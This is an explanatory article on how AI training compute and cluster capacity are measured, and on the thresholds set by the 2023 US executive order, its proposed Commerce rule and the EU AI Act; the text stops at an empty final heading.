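# FLOP limits on trained models and FLOP/s limits on cloud computing capacity

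## What FLOP and FLOP/s measure

Developers train a large AI model by running text or other data through it, comparing its predictions with the data, and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error. A large model has billions of parameters and learns from trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the arithmetic takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Some developers own those chips, while others rent computing capacity in data centres run by cloud providers. Since 2023, the United States and the European Union have both written numerical limits on this computation into their rules, and researchers have proposed further limits for international agreements.

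Two kinds of limit are in use. A training-compute limit is a threshold on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model above the threshold stays above it wherever anyone copies or runs it. A capacity limit is a threshold on how fast a chip, a cluster or a rented group of chips can compute. It applies to the hardware whether the chips are training a model, answering users' questions, forecasting the weather or standing idle. Depending on the rule, crossing a threshold triggers a reporting duty, a licence requirement or, in some proposals, a ban.

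Both limits are based on the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. FLOP measure an amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the computation that goes into a model to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, a training-compute limit applies to the distance and a capacity limit applies to the car's top speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP/s, executes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. This figure assumes that the chip works at top speed throughout, which chips in real training runs do not.

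The abbreviations for the quantity and the speed are often easy to confuse. Many papers write "FLOPs" for the quantity and "FLOPS" for the speed, and chip makers list speeds in "teraFLOPS", trillions of operations per second. Some texts also count operations on integers (whole numbers), so Heim and Koessler refer to "operations" in general, although most AI training currently uses floating-point operations.

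### Estimating training compute from the model

A developer can estimate training compute from the design of the model and the size of the dataset:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 counts the operations for one parameter as the model processes one token in training. In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, the chip multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 operations. In the backward pass, where the training software works out how to reduce the error, the chip performs about 4 more, because it has to calculate how the error depends on the parameter and how it depends on the input. The convention goes back to Kaplan and colleagues in 2020. It covers only the dominant part of the work, so actual computation varies with the implementation, as *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer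 to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) notes.

Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind presented in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. *MLSYSIM* (2026) calculates its training compute as 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Parameters and tokens count equally in this product, so a small model trained on enough tokens can take more FLOP to train than a large one. *UberWeb* (2026) lists the open model Qwen3-8B with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which gives 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, almost three times Chinchilla's total.

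A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, known as experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so most of its parameters are not used for any given token. Researchers usually enter only the active parameters (those used for each token) into the formula, as *UberWeb* and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) do. Entering all the parameters would mostly count arithmetic that the chips never performed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a model with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. Its pre-training (the long first stage on general data) covered 23.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with active parameters and 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 21 times as much, with all parameters.

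Even with the right parameters, the factor of 6 is an approximation. According to *Hugging Carbon* (2026), it typically falls between 5 and 8, depending on the relative amounts of computation in different parts of the model. For Beam, that gives 2.8 to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Software can count operations as the model executes them, but someone still has to decide which operations to include. The counter in *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that do machine-learning research, includes the large matrix calculations but leaves out normalisation steps and parameter updates.

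When Heim and Koessler wrote, there was no agreed standard for measuring training compute. They did not think the details were critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a model a factor of ten away from a threshold, but it is little help to a developer whose planned run is within 30% of one.

The calculation is different for later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and is trained to make high-scoring ones more likely. Generating an answer takes only forward passes. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts one forward pass to generate the text, one to compare it with a reference copy of the model, and a forward and backward pass to update the parameters. These take 2, 2 and 6 operations per active parameter for each generated token,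 or about 10 in total.

### Estimating training compute from the hardware

An outsider may know nothing about a model's design but know which chips its developer ran and for how long. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) gives the formula for that case:

training compute = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × time in seconds

A chip's peak rate is the highest speed its maker says it can reach in theory. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a real workload achieves. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) explains that utilisation stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory, messages from other chips, and software.

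Take a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a data-centre chip with a peak rate of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Suppose that it trains one model for 90 days at 40% utilisation:

- 10,000 chips × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s = 9.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s at peak
- 9.9 × 10^18 × 0.4 = about 4.0 × 10^18 FLOP/s achieved
- 4.0 × 10^18 × 7,776,000 seconds = about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Each formula can be used to check the other. Training a model with 405 billion parameters, all active, on about 12.7 trillion tokens would take the same 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Beam's pre-training would take about ten days on the same cluster.

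Utilisation is the least certain number in the calculation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, for Llama 3 405B, each H100 delivered 430 trillion FLOP/s, or 43% of the peak, on 8,192 chips, and 380 trillion, or 38%, on 16,384 chips with much longer passages of text. The training runs in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, averaged 558 trillion FLOP/s per H100, or 56%. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* recommends 30% as a baseline where nobody has published a measurement. Over 90 days the example cluster would deliver 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 4.3 × 10^25 at 56%, so an outsider who knows the exact chips and dates can still be wrong by nearly a factor of two.

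Utilisation also has two definitions, one counting all the operations the chips perform and the other only those the model needs. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them when needed. The formula with the 6 leaves out these repeated operations. Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, ran at 57.8% utilisation by the first definition and 46.2% by the second. *MLSYSIM* attributes the gap to this recalculation and to traffic between two groups of chips. The first figure is a quarter larger, so the total for a single training run can differ by about that much depending on which operations a rule counts.

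The hardware formula is most useful where token counts are missing. Reflection's reinforcement learning for Beam ran for four weeks on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips, a newer and faster type than the H100. If each chip achieved only a tenth of an H100's 16-bit peak, a conservative assumption, the training used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, three quarters of the estimate for pre-training. The one-tenth figure is a guess, and a chip that generates text in this kind of training may do less arithmetic than one might expect. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with Heim and Koessler's 2024 assumption that fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute and at most about 14%. They recommended counting pre-training alone partly because of that assumption.

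### Number formats and "sparse" figures

A chip's peak rate applies to a particular number format, which sets how many bits represent each number. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can move and multiply more of them in the same time. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers.

NVIDIA's product page for the H100 lists 1,979 teraFLOPS at 16 bits and 3,958 at 8 bits, twice the rates that engineers divide by when they calculate utilisation. An asterisk marks these figures as "with sparsity", and the values without it are half as large, according to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a specification page for a university cluster. With sparsity, the chip skips multiplications by zero when zeros fill half of a matrix in a fixed pattern. Ordinary training uses dense matrices, which lack that pattern, so it cannot reach the sparse rate.

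One cluster therefore has several capacities on paper:

| Convention | One H100, trillion operations per second | 10,000 H100s, operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 989 | 9.9 × 10^18 |
| 16-bit, sparse | 1,979 | 2.0 × 10^19 |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 | 2.0 × 10^19 |
| 8-bit, sparse | 3,958 | 4.0 × 10^19 |

This cluster would exceed a capacity limit of 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s under the other three conventions, but not under the first. If a rule doesn't specify the number format, the reader has to choose which format to use.

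Training the model takes the same number of operations at 8 bits as at 16, and each counts as one FLOP, so the number format does not change the total that the developer has to report under a training-compute limit. If the cluster kept its 40% utilisation after a switch to 8-bit numbers, it would reach 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 45 days instead of 90.

Chips also differ in how close they come to their stated peaks. In tests in *LLMQ* (2025), a study of training on cheaper hardware, a large matrix multiplication on Nvidia's L40S reached only about 270 of the advertised 362 trillion FLOP/s, while a 5060 Ti, a consumer graphics card, reached 108% of its stated peak. For the H100, *Deep Ignorance* cites an achievable maximum of 794.5 trillion FLOP/s, about 80% of the stated rate. Memory speed and the connections between chips also affect performance, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*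 (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for halting large training runs, concludes that they are too complex and variable to serve as a clear trigger. A regulator who uses the stated peak loses some accuracy but gets a figure that anyone can look up.

### Total processing performance

US export controls deal with the problem of formats through a unit called total processing performance (TPP), which helps to decide which chips need an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department's export-control agency, contains the definition in a technical note:

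TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). The factor 2 is there because the industry usually counts each computation as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS normally equals the speed on the maker's datasheet. The bit length is the length of the longest input to the multiplication. For a chip with several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs.

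The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 at both 16 bits (989 × 16) and 8 bits (1,979 × 8). The chip does twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long, and multiplying by the bit length cancels the gain. In the note's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits also give the same TPP, 4,800. A TPP threshold therefore does not need to specify a number format.

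The cancellation is exact only where halving the bits doubles the speed, which is not always the case. In its basic 32-bit mode the H100 reaches 67 trillion FLOP/s, which would give a TPP of only about 2,100. Under the note, a chip's TPP is therefore the highest value that any format yields. The exporter has to use the highest rate that the manufacturer claims for dense matrices. Using the starred figures in Nvidia's table, which assume sparse matrices, would give about 31,700, double the correct value. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, adds that the calculation applies up to the level of the circuit board, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by mounting several weaker chips on one board.

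The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of the TPPs of all the chips that a rule covers. Ten thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 158 million. Dividing by 16 gives their combined 16-bit speed, about 9.9 million trillion operations per second, or 9.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Because TPP measures speed, a chip's TPP is the same after three years of work as on its first day.

### Why a speed limit does not cap the total

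Multiplying a rate in FLOP/s by a length of time gives a total in FLOP. A common unit for this total is the petaflop-day, the work done by a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s for one day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The 90-day run in the example comes to about 356,000 petaflop-days.

Suppose now that a rule holds every developer to 10^19 FLOP/s at 16 bits and sets no limit on time. The cluster of 10,000 H100s just fits. At 40% utilisation its total depends on the developer's patience:

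| Length of run | Training compute |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 year | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 2 years | 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP |

A stricter FLOP/s limit makes a training run take longer. With 1,000 chips instead of 10,000, the developer needs 900 days to reach 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Such a delay is costly, and a low enough limit could make a run pointless in practice, but the rule would not forbid the developer from reaching that total. To cap total FLOP, a rule has to limit either the number of operations over a stated period, or both the speed and the time for which one customer may use it. In the second case, the largest possible run is the permitted speed times the permitted time, and utilisation below 100% reduces the actual total.

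A model's total training FLOP doesn't determine the size of the cluster that trained it. A model trained with 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP may have used 10,000 H100s for three months or 30,000 for one month. A training-compute limit treats both cases the same way, although a capacity limit might have applied only to the larger cluster.

### Why regulators count computation at all

Legislators who worry about AI mostly worry about what a model can do, such as help someone build a weapon or break into computer networks. Training computation is a proxy for these abilities, and the main argument for using it is that it can be estimated before training, whereas abilities can be tested only once a model exists. A developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training begins, so it can estimate the total computation and notify a regulator before there is a model.

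Training compute also correlates with capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and a model's prediction error, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler add that the total is easy to calculate, that a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's secrets, and that it rises with cost, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that tests of dangerous capabilities cannot serve as the main trigger even once a model exists, because they cover only the dangers that somebody thought to test for.

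Training compute correlates much less closely with particular skills than with prediction error. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early models in the development of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Other researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. Either way, it would have been hard to predict the next model's abilities from training compute alone. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, questioned in 2024 whether training compute tracks risk at all and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete, partly because better training methods achieve the same ability with less computation. Heim and Koessler grant that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They would use a compute threshold only as a first filter,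 to trigger notification and testing, and would base the developer's required safeguards mostly on the test results.

Computing capacity is less directly tied to risk than training compute is. The owner of a large cluster could train a powerful model but may use the cluster only to run models that others have trained. Heim and Koessler point out that merely possessing the hardware is enough to trigger a capacity threshold. However, a regulator can calculate a cluster's capacity from purchase records and a datasheet before any training starts.

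## The 2023 US executive order: one limit for models and one for clusters

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 set a training-compute limit for models and a capacity limit for clusters. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the order as the first working example of a compute threshold. Anyone who crossed either limit had to report to the federal government, but did not need permission to train or release a model or a licence to build a large cluster.

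### Who had to report, and what

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose the reporting duties under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. One duty applied to companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to do so. They had to report any current or planned training, who held the model weights, and how they protected both from theft and tampering. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, companies had to report any results they already had on, for example, whether a model could help with biological weapons, discover software vulnerabilities, or replicate itself.

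The reporting duty for clusters applied more broadly than the one for models. Any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. A cloud provider would have had to report its hardware even if it had never trained a model.

The order left the final limits to the Secretary of Commerce, who was to define them in consultation with the intelligence and security departments and update them regularly. Until then, the duties applied to:

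- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, with more than 10^23 operations
- any computing cluster in a single data centre, connected at over 100 Gbit/s (billion bits per second), with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI

### The limits for models

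A model with 405 billion parameters reaches 10^26 FLOP after about 41 trillion training tokens, by the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated that a run of that size on A100 chips would take about 150 million chip-hours and cost about $119 million, assuming 16-bit numbers, 60% utilisation and 80 cents per chip-hour. The same post gives a lower estimate of $69 million, which rises to $104 million with 50% added for bugs and failed runs.

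At first the limit covered almost nobody. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* puts 10^26 at roughly five times the compute used to train GPT-4 and reports no known model above that figure at the time of writing. But training compute grows about fourfold a year, so it increases fivefold in about 14 months, which explains why the order required the Secretary to keep updating the limits.

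The biological limit is a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. On Clark's A100 assumptions, that much computation costs about $119,000, which a university laboratory could afford. A hundred H100s at 40% utilisation would finish it in 29 days. The case for a lower limit is that a specialised model can be dangerous without being large. Researchers who repurposed MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons agents. Even a limit of 10^23 may be too high for biology. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which cites the MegaSyn case, also warns that in some fields training takes so little computation that a compute threshold may not be a practical restriction.

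The biological limit also fits poorly with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Under Section 3, such a model must, among other things, be trained on "broad data" and have at least tens of billions of parameters. A model trained only on protein sequences arguably fails the first condition, and it can easily fail the second, since a 5-billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 FLOP after 3.3 trillion tokens. The interim limits, however, applied to "any model" above the figure, which suggests that the drafters wanted reports on biological models whether or not they met the full definition. A developer with a small biological model could still have argued that it did not have to report.

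Section 3 also defines a floating-point operation oddly, as "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers. An assignment stores a value, and the usual formulas for training compute don't count assignments. Read literally, the definition would have made developers count each time a chip stored a number, so their totals would no longer have been comparable with published estimates.

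### The cluster definition, clause by clause

A cluster had to meet every part of the definition before its owner had to report it.

The machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter". A regulator could check this from addresses and site plans if everyone agreed on what a single data centre was, but the order did not define the term. Large sites often have several buildings. Heise's *Zettascale10*, a news report on a cluster of 800,000 chips that Oracle plans to spread over multiple data centres, shows eight data centres under construction at one of the sites, in Abilene, Texas. Two neighbouring buildings with 60,000 H100s each would have a peak rate at 16 bits of 5.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s per building, which is below the limit, but 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s together, which is above it. The owner's duty to report would have depended on whether the regulator counted them as one data centre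 or two. The wording also left out clusters at distant sites that train one model together.

"Transitively connected" is a mathematical term for being linked directly or through a chain of other links. If machine A has a link to machine B, and B has one to C, then A and C are transitively connected. The wording matters for large clusters because their machines communicate through layers of switches, and hardly any two are linked directly. To apply the test, a regulator would take the network diagram, remove every link at or below 100 Gbit/s, and see which machines are still connected. Each remaining group is one cluster. Two halls full of chips would count as one cluster if a single cable faster than 100 Gbit/s ran between them, although that cable would have far too little bandwidth for the halls to train a model together efficiently.

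The speed condition separates machines that can work on one model from a building full of unrelated servers. Machines that train a model together exchange updates after every batch of data, and slow links leave the chips waiting. At 16 bits, one copy of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 gigabytes, which a 100 Gbit/s link needs about 65 seconds to carry. A regulator could find the rated speeds in the purchase records for switches and network cards. However, the order did not specify whether the speed applied to a port, a cable or a whole machine. If a machine has eight network ports of 100 Gbit/s each, no single port exceeds the limit, but together they carry 800 Gbit/s. Links inside a machine would hardly ever have determined whether a cluster met the speed condition, because they are much faster than the limit. On the H100 they run at 900 gigabytes per second, or 7,200 Gbit/s, according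 to NVIDIA (2022).

"Theoretical maximum computing capacity" means the combined peak rate of a cluster's chips, which a regulator could calculate from an inventory. An owner could not escape the limit by pointing to low utilisation or idle chips. The clause's weakness is that the order did not specify a number format or whether to use dense or sparse rates.

The last words, "for training AI", could describe either the cluster's purpose or its capacity. If they describe its purpose, a regulator would have to look at what the owner used the cluster for, and a cluster that only answered chatbot users' questions would be exempt. If they describe its capacity, the regulator would count only speeds that a chip can reach in training. The second reading fits better, because the reporting duty applied to anyone who possessed a cluster, and an owner can switch from running models to training them at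 any time.

On that reading, the wording excludes some advertised speeds but does not resolve the most important ambiguity. Oracle's figure for its planned cluster is 16 zettaflops (1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s), or 160 times the order's limit, but Heise points out that this is for 4-bit numbers. At 16 bits, the same chips would reach perhaps a quarter of that speed, or less. A regulator could decline to count a 4-bit speed if developers used the format only to run models, not to train them. That argument does not exclude the H100's 8-bit speed, because NVIDIA presented the 8-bit floating-point format as a way to speed up training as well as use.

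### How many chips, and how long a run

The number of H100s that make up a reportable cluster therefore depends on which line of the datasheet the regulator uses:

| Peak rate used | H100s needed for 10^20 operations per second | Time for those chips to reach 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit training at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | about 101,000 | 29 days |
| 8-bit, dense, or 16-bit, sparse | about 50,500 | 58 days |
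| 8-bit, sparse | about 25,300 | 116 days |

From the same datasheet, an owner with 60,000 H100s in one building could have concluded in good faith that the order did not apply, and a regulator could have concluded that it did.

The top row also shows that the limits for models and clusters were roughly matched in practice, because the smallest reportable cluster could produce a reportable model in about a month. A cluster with a 16-bit peak rate of exactly 10^20 FLOP/s achieves 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 40% utilisation. At that speed, it reaches the model limit of 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The run would take 39 days at 30% utilisation and 21 days at 56%. Section 4.2 does not explain where either limit comes from.

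A developer could still cross one limit without crossing the other, because section 4.2(b) treated the two separately for developers and cluster owners. The cluster of 10,000 H100s from the earlier examples has a tenth of the reportable capacity, but if it spent 293 days training one model, the developer would have had to report the model. The owner of 101,000 H100s who trained each model for only a week would have had to report the cluster but none of the models, each of which would take about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an article by Zach Harned for the law firm Fenwick, describes the 10^26 limit as applying only to models trained on a cluster above the capacity limit. That is true only of section 4.2(c), which dealt with the foreign customers of cloud providers.

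A cluster of 100,000 chips was enormous when the order appeared. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that by 2025 the leading AI supercomputers had more than that many chips, and that the hardware for each supercomputer cost billions of dollars.

### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory one-off survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. On 11 September 2024 the bureau published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have replaced the survey with regular reports.

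Under the proposal, anyone above a limit would have emailed the bureau every quarter with a list of activities planned for the next six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would have covered plans up to 15 October. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, to be answered within 30 days. A company that reported activities in one quarter and had none afterwards would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the limits at the time, all of them well-resourced technology firms.

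The proposal kept the headline numbers and rewrote much of the text around them:

| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 limit applies to | a model | a training run |
| Biological models above 10^23 | same reporting duty | separate survey |
| Location of the cluster | a single data centre | no condition |
| Network speed | over 100 Gbit/s | over 300 Gbit/s |
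| Cluster capacity | 10^20 operations per second | more than 10^20 operations per second |
| Sparse rates | not mentioned | excluded |
| One multiply-accumulate | not mentioned | two operations |
| Number format | not specified | not specified |

The change to location widens the definition of a reportable cluster, while the change to network speed narrows it. Without the single-data-centre condition, the two neighbouring buildings with 60,000 H100s each would form one reportable cluster if a 400 Gbit/s link connected them. Harned notes that SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, also omitted this condition but copied the order's figures for network speed and capacity. The proposed rule kept the phrase "data center networking", so an owner could still have argued that a long-distance line between two cities did not qualify.

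The higher network speed threshold, by contrast, would have exempted some clusters from reporting. In its 2022 comparison of the two chips, NVIDIA paired A100 clusters with network equipment that runs at 200 Gbit/s per port and H100 clusters with the next generation, which runs at 400 Gbit/s. The proposed threshold of 300 Gbit/s falls between the two, so the owner of a very large cluster with the older equipment would have had to report it under the order but not under the proposed rule, even if all its chips were in one building.

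Excluding sparse rates removed the lowest chip count, 25,300, but did not specify which number format to use. Owners would still have had to choose between 16-bit rates, at which about 101,000 H100s reach the limit, and 8-bit rates, at which about 50,500 do. The bureau could have avoided this choice by using total processing performance, the unit in its own export controls, because an H100 has the same value in both formats.

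The note on multiply-accumulate computations also kept owners from halving a cluster's calculated capacity by counting each of these computations as one operation instead of the industry's usual two. The proposal dropped the order's definition of a floating-point operation, including its reference to assignments.

The proposed rule may have missed some models that the order covered. The order's limit applied to the computation used to train a model, whereas the proposed rule's limit applied to a "training run", defined as any process by which a model learns from data. The definition mentioned techniques used in pre-training and in fine-tuning, but it did not require developers to add the stages together. For example, a developer might use 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning afterwards. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP is above the order's limit, but if each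 stage counts as its own run, neither reaches the limit in the proposed rule. This would rarely have mattered when developers spent only a few per cent of their compute after pre-training, but it could matter for models with long reinforcement learning.

### Revocation

The bureau took comments on the proposal until 11 October 2024. In November, AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as not finalised. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), and the White House reported the revocation to Congress that March in *House Document 119-28* (2025).

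Revoking the order removed the instruction to collect reports. Executive Order 14179 then required agencies to review everything they had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* described the future of the proposed rules as uncertain at that point. The quarterly reports had not begun, so the January 2024 survey was the main result of the reporting requirement. State legislators later used the 10^26 figure in their own laws.

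President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on 2 June 2026. It encourages developers of the most advanced systems to give the government access to a model 30 days before its public release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An earlier outline had suggested 90 days. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out licensing or preclearance. Biden's order had required companies to report a large training run while they were still planning it.

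## The EU AI Act and US state laws: which computation counts toward a model's total

The 10^26 limit in the 2023 executive order led to one survey and an unfinished rule. By contrast, the European Union has applied a training-compute limit since 2 August 2025 and California since 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027. Whether a model near a limit exceeds it depends on which computation counts toward the total. For example, the developer has to know whether to include the computation used to generate training data, or to run a round of reinforcement learning after the model's release. The European Commission has published several pages of counting rules, while the three state laws each cover the question in one sentence, with almost the same wording.

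### The presumption in Article 51

The EU AI Act sorts general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, into two tiers. A provider (broadly, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market) must document any general-purpose model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For a model "with systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against cyberattack. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they are in this upper tier.

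*Article 51*, as published online by the European Commission, places a model in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These are hard to establish before a model exists, so a general-purpose model is presumed to have them when the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the cluster of 10,000 H100s from the earlier examples reaches that total in about 29 days.

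The article also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted in the Act. Recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls the figure an "initial threshold" and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust it. In late November 2026 the Commission's online copy of the Act still gave 10^25. That copy follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the amendments from the Digital Omnibus on AI, and it shows no changes to Article 51.

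The Act sets no compute figure for the lower tier, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) does. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure after it stopped using as reference examples the models that academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research. The criterion is only indicative. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

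The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the interpretation they set out. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Rebuttal and designation

When a provider notifies the European Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP, it can argue that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, but it has to supply the evidence. The Commission expects actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, size and training. It accepts the case only if the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question. To decide, it compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification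 and considers how far the model's total exceeds the threshold.

The Commission doesn't treat "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level, so the provider of a model just above the threshold should find it easier over time to rebut the presumption that the model has them, even if the threshold isn't amended. If the largest training runs keep growing about fourfold a year, a model with a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP will fall further behind the most advanced models each year.

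Safeguards such as filters against dangerous requests don't help a provider argue that its model is harmless, because the Commission regards them as part of the risk reduction that providers in the upper tier must carry out anyway. The provider's duties apply while the Commission considers its arguments and end only when the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted them. If the facts later change substantially, the provider has to notify the Commission again.

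The Commission can also place a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP in the upper tier. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of experts that advises on enforcement. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the training computation (or its estimated cost, duration or energy use) and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The duties start when the Commission informs the provider. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

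### What goes into the EU total

Under Recital 111, cumulative computation covers the work a provider does before deployment to make the model more capable, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The guidelines' general rule is that providers should count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Several of the activities that providers must count closely resemble ones they can leave out.

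| Counts toward the total | Can be left out |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the provider discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that the provider merges into the model or starts from | Training a parent model for distillation |
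| | Evaluations and red-team tests |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Recalculating intermediate results to save memory |

Small differences in how a provider uses generated data can sometimes change what it has to count. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed them to find the 10. It counts none of the compute for a failed data-generation experiment if it throws away all the results. A provider that uses even a small part of the data from a mostly failed experiment therefore has a reason to count the compute for the whole dataset.

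Reusing an older model's weights also counts differently from reusing its outputs. A provider that starts from the weights has to add all the computation used to train them. If it instead trains a new model on the older model's outputs, it can leave out the older model's training but has to count the computation that produced the outputs if they are not public.

The annex with the counting rules excludes the reward models used in reinforcement learning but does not mention reinforcement learning itself, which the general rule still covers. The answers a model generates during reinforcement learning are, in effect, private synthetic data, and the updates that follow change its parameters directly. A provider would have trouble arguing that either the generation or the updates had not contributed to the model's capabilities.

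Two of the rules clarify how to apply the estimation formulas. Providers count every operation equally, whatever the number format, and they can leave out recalculated results. Leaving these out for Google's PaLM would mean using the lower of the two utilisation figures, 46.2%.

All of this applies to the 10^25 threshold. For the 10^23 criterion, the guidelines count only computation that directly contributes to parameter updates, which excludes generating synthetic data.

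### Estimates, errors and notification

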